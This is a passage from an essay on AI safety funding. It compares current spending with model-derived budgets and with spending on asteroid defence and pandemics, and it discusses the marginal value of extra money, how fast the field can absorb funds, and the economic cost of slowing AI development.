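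The bottom three rows come from Jones's model without the correction for ten years' cost. People who think AI is more dangerous than he assumes can still defend budgets of that size. With the correction, the model gives a budget of 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk.

Better estimates of spending wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the gap much. The two spending estimates differ by a factor of six, while the largest budget is nearly 90 times the smallest one above zero.

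The low spending estimate is probably too low, though. Anthropic's draft prospectus doesn't disclose its safety spending, but the company has said that 6% of its computing for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use cost the company at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. At that rate, 6% is about $710 million a year, which is $620 million more than the low estimate assumed for Anthropic's safety computing. The low estimate also assumed that all other companies together spend half as much as Anthropic, so their share rises by $310 million. If the week was typical and Anthropic defines safety narrowly, the low world total rises by $930 million,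 from $1.3 billion to about $2.2 billion, and the ratios in the last column fall by about 40%.

The gap is larger for the whole world. If all countries shared the cost, the corrected baseline would give a budget of about $2 trillion a year, or 270 to 1,500 times what the world spends.

### What the published claims compare

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* divides an American budget of $290 billion to $1.5 trillion by global spending of "just over $100m" in 2024. Comparing an American budget with world spending understates the gap. But the $100 million figure was too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million that year. $290 billion is 49 to 290 times American spending in 2026, so the claimed gap should now be about two orders of magnitude.

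*The Economics of p(doom)* puts society's willingness to pay to reduce the risk at 10% of consumption or more, and actual spending at "close to zero percent" of the world's consumption or GDP. Because the first figure is a willingness to pay, the ratio between them is a ceiling on the gap. If the world consumes a little over half of its output, 10% of consumption is about $7 trillion a year, or 950 to 5,400 times actual spending. The paper also cites an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, which indicates what researchers work on but not how much safety work would be enough.

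Jones told Gilson that the right amount is far more than current spending, but the article doesn't say how much is spent now. According to the extension of his model based on foreign aid, the United States spends $1–2 billion a year and should spend at least about $100 billion a year, which is 50 to 100 times as much.

Shulman and Thornley's package included up to $10 billion over ten years for AI. Americans now spend at least $1 billion a year, so the gap has closed by that published benchmark. But most of that money is private, and Shulman and Thornley were writing about what the government should do. They also never claimed that a second billion a year would be wasted.

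### Asteroids, pandemics and reactors

Another way to judge the gap is to compare spending on AI risk with spending on asteroid defence. NASA's budget for asteroid defence was roughly $300 million in 2025, according to Chevalier. She puts the chance of an impact that destroys the United States or a large part of it at 2.4 in a million per year without any defence. A 1% risk from AI over ten years, or 0.1% per year, is about 400 times as high. To spend as much per unit of risk on AI as on asteroids, the United States would need about $125 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP.

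If the superforecasters' 0.38% probability is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the same rule gives $6 billion a year, about the top estimate of what the country already spends. So even this comparison, which doesn't require putting a value on life, depends on whose probability one uses.

It is also a poor rule for setting budgets, because it ignores how much the money can reduce the risk. NASA has shown that it can move an asteroid, but AI safety research has produced no equally conclusive result. The asteroid budget is also a product of politics and may itself be too small. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that Congress and the President had maintained funding for asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

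More money goes to pandemics than to AI safety. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a budget of about $8 billion in 2018, which is more than even the high estimate of worldwide spending on AI safety, though the agency deals with every kind of disease. The United States lost 4% of its GDP during Covid-19, which would be $1.2 trillion today. That is at least 200 times what the country spends on AI safety, but it was mostly the cost of a disaster already under way.

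Spending to prevent nuclear accidents is harder to compare, because much of it is part of the price of a reactor. A power company pays for the containment building, the spare pumps and the trained operators along with the rest of the plant. Most of the cost of AI safety might likewise end up in the price of the product, and a separate count of safety spending would then miss it.

### The next billion dollars

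A government can decide whether to spend a little more without knowing the optimal budget. There are about 340 million Americans, and at $10 million each their lives are worth $3,400 trillion. An extra $1 billion is therefore worth spending if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 3 in 10 million.

| How lives are valued | Reduction that $1 billion must achieve |
|---|---|
| Americans at $10 million each | 2.9 in 10 million |
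| Americans at Jones's value after a ten-year wait | 4.3 in 10 million |
| Americans at $750,000, as asteroid spending implies | 39 in 10 million |
| Everyone on Earth, in proportion to income | 0.7 in 10 million |

The first figure is one part in 34,000 of a 1% risk, or about 3 in 10 million. Jones's baseline falls short of that, because its first billion dollars lowers the risk by only about 1 in 10 million. Shulman and Thornley assume that their package lowers the risk by an average of 25 in 10 million per billion dollars, well above the first figure.

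Few people can intuitively tell 3 in 10 million from 3 in a billion, so it helps to break the claim into parts that people can argue about. Suppose $1 billion has a 1 in 50 chance of producing a reliable way to detect when an AI system is deceiving its makers. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10 chance that companies use it and would otherwise have had nothing as good, and that it then prevents 1 in 20 of the catastrophes that would have happened. If the risk of extinction is 1%, the $1 billion lowers it by 10 in 10 million, more than three times the reduction needed to justify the spending. If each of the three guesses is twice as high as it should be, the reduction is only 1.25 in 10 million, which is too small to justify it.

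These guesses are invented, but they show what a supporter of the spending has to believe. The best argument for that belief is that the field is small and the problem is new, so some promising work is probably unfunded. One research result can also protect against every system companies later build.

One argument against spending more is that donations may replace money companies would have spent anyway. If a company cuts its own safety budget by 60 cents for every dollar a donor gives, each donated dollar adds only 40 cents to safety spending. Another argument is that the people closest to the work can't say what it achieves. Anthropic's draft prospectus describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear, according to The Indian Express, although "returns" may mean profits in a document for investors.

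### How much money the field can use

The best budget for the town's dam may be $3 million, but the town can't spend that much this year if its only crew can do $200,000 worth of work. Similarly, a large programme may have a high average value per dollar even though an extra dollar this year would buy almost nothing.

Few people do AI safety research or manage grants for it. About 1,250 people worked as AI safety researchers in 2025, so the $56 billion in the second row of the first table would come to $45 million each. According to Manifund's list of donors, only about 110 full-time staff work on AI safety grants, two of them at the OpenAI Foundation. At this year's rate of about $17 million per staff member, the donors would need more than 3,000 extra staff to give away $56 billion.

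Institutions also take time to grow. OpenAI's nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024, then pledged in March 2026 to give $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The pledge, which covers all its causes, is about 130 times what it gave in 2024, and the foundation was still looking for an executive director.

A lack of ideas may be the tightest limit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that building AI that is safe by design will take scientific breakthroughs, which can't be bought on demand. It also predicts that companies will fund too little of this exploratory work, because each would have to pay upfront for discoveries its rivals could use. So the shortage of ideas is partly due to a shortage of money. The paper suggests that the government could make AI companies buy insurance from a jointly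 owned insurer, which would fund safety research for all of them.

Funders offering small grants can find more projects than one might expect. The British government's Alignment Project supported some 60 projects in eight countries in its first round, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The programme's £27 million also has to cover a second round, so the first-round grants average at most about £450,000. At that size, it would take about 1,800 projects to spend $1 billion.

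Far more money could go to computing power for safety research, and companies could provide much of that computing power by reallocating chips they already have. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. If Anthropic raised the share of its research computing that goes to safety from 6% to a third, its spending on computing for safety would rise from about $0.7 billion to $4 billion a year. Researchers would still need to think of experiments worth running with the extra computing.

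AI systems could do some of that thinking. In the same sample week, Anthropic gave safety 12% of the computing it used for AI-driven research, twice safety's share of its research computing overall. If AI systems can do useful safety research, funders can buy research without waiting years for people to train. But people have to check the results, especially when the research is about whether AI systems can be trusted.

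Security and testing could put more money to use soon because they rely on existing trades. Companies can hire guards, buy tamper-resistant hardware and pay outsiders to try to break into their data centres. Prizes avoid the need to choose whom to fund, and they cost almost nothing if nobody wins. But judges must be able to tell whether a prize's goal has been met, and they couldn't do that for a goal like "make superintelligence safe".

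Political campaigns can also use a great deal of money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that groups favouring AI safety have become a major source of money in American elections. (A PAC, or political action committee, raises money to influence elections.) Their main opponent started with over $100 million but reported no new donations in the latest quarter. A law that binds every company might do more than any research grant. But an advertisement can provoke an opposing one, so a billion dollars of campaigning may achieve much less than the amount suggests.

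If American spending doubled every year, it would take three to six years to reach $56 billion and six to eight to reach $310 billion. Growth like that has happened from a small base. NASA's asteroid budget grew by more than 4,000% in ten years, according to the title of an article Chevalier cites. But if the danger is ten years away, a field that needs eight years to reach its proper size will be too small for most of the time in which the money was supposed to help. So the limits on how fast the field can grow are a reason to pay now for training, grantmakers and laboratories, even if these do little to reduce the risk this year.

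### Paying by going slower

A slowdown needs no extra researchers, but society loses output, and counts of safety spending leave out that loss. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. The company's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter. If the delay cost a tenth of one month's revenue, that would be about $380 million, more than half of the company's estimated yearly spending on computing for safety.

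The payment could be much larger for a whole country. If AI would add one percentage point a year to American growth, delaying it by a year would leave output about 1% lower in each of the following years. That is $310 billion a year, the same as Jones's minimum budget, or $3.1 trillion over ten years. By the test used for the next billion dollars, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least about 0.09 percentage points, roughly a tenth of a 1% risk.

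Gans argues in *i think we will be ok* that slowing AI sharply is the only known remedy. If he is right, most of what society should give up to reduce the risk would come from slowing down, and even a perfect count of research budgets would not include it. Companies have little reason to slow down alone. Jones describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each expects the others to race whatever it does. The blogger thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does.

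Gan models a slowdown that requires less sacrifice, in which a company moves computing power from customers to safety researchers. At the start, the company uses half of its computing power to make AI more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Over an 18-month period of rapid progress, customers lose about two months' worth of services, and no advance in AI is delayed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, so they can't show that the trade would succeed. They do show that much of the sacrifice could take the form of slower chatbots rather than delayed advances.

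The company could instead take the computing from its work on more capable models. Gan finds this cheaper when the company uses little of its computing to serve customers. One leading company spent at least 73% of its computing budget on other uses, according to its 2026 accounts.

Some safety work instead speeds AI up, as training models to follow instructions did. Suppose a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by half a percentage point. Safety work that brought AI forward by one day would then add 137 in 10 million to the risk, nearly 50 times the reduction that $1 billion of spending must achieve to be worthwhile. On the growth assumption above, having AI a day earlier would add about $8.5 billion in output, while the added risk would cost about $47 billion.
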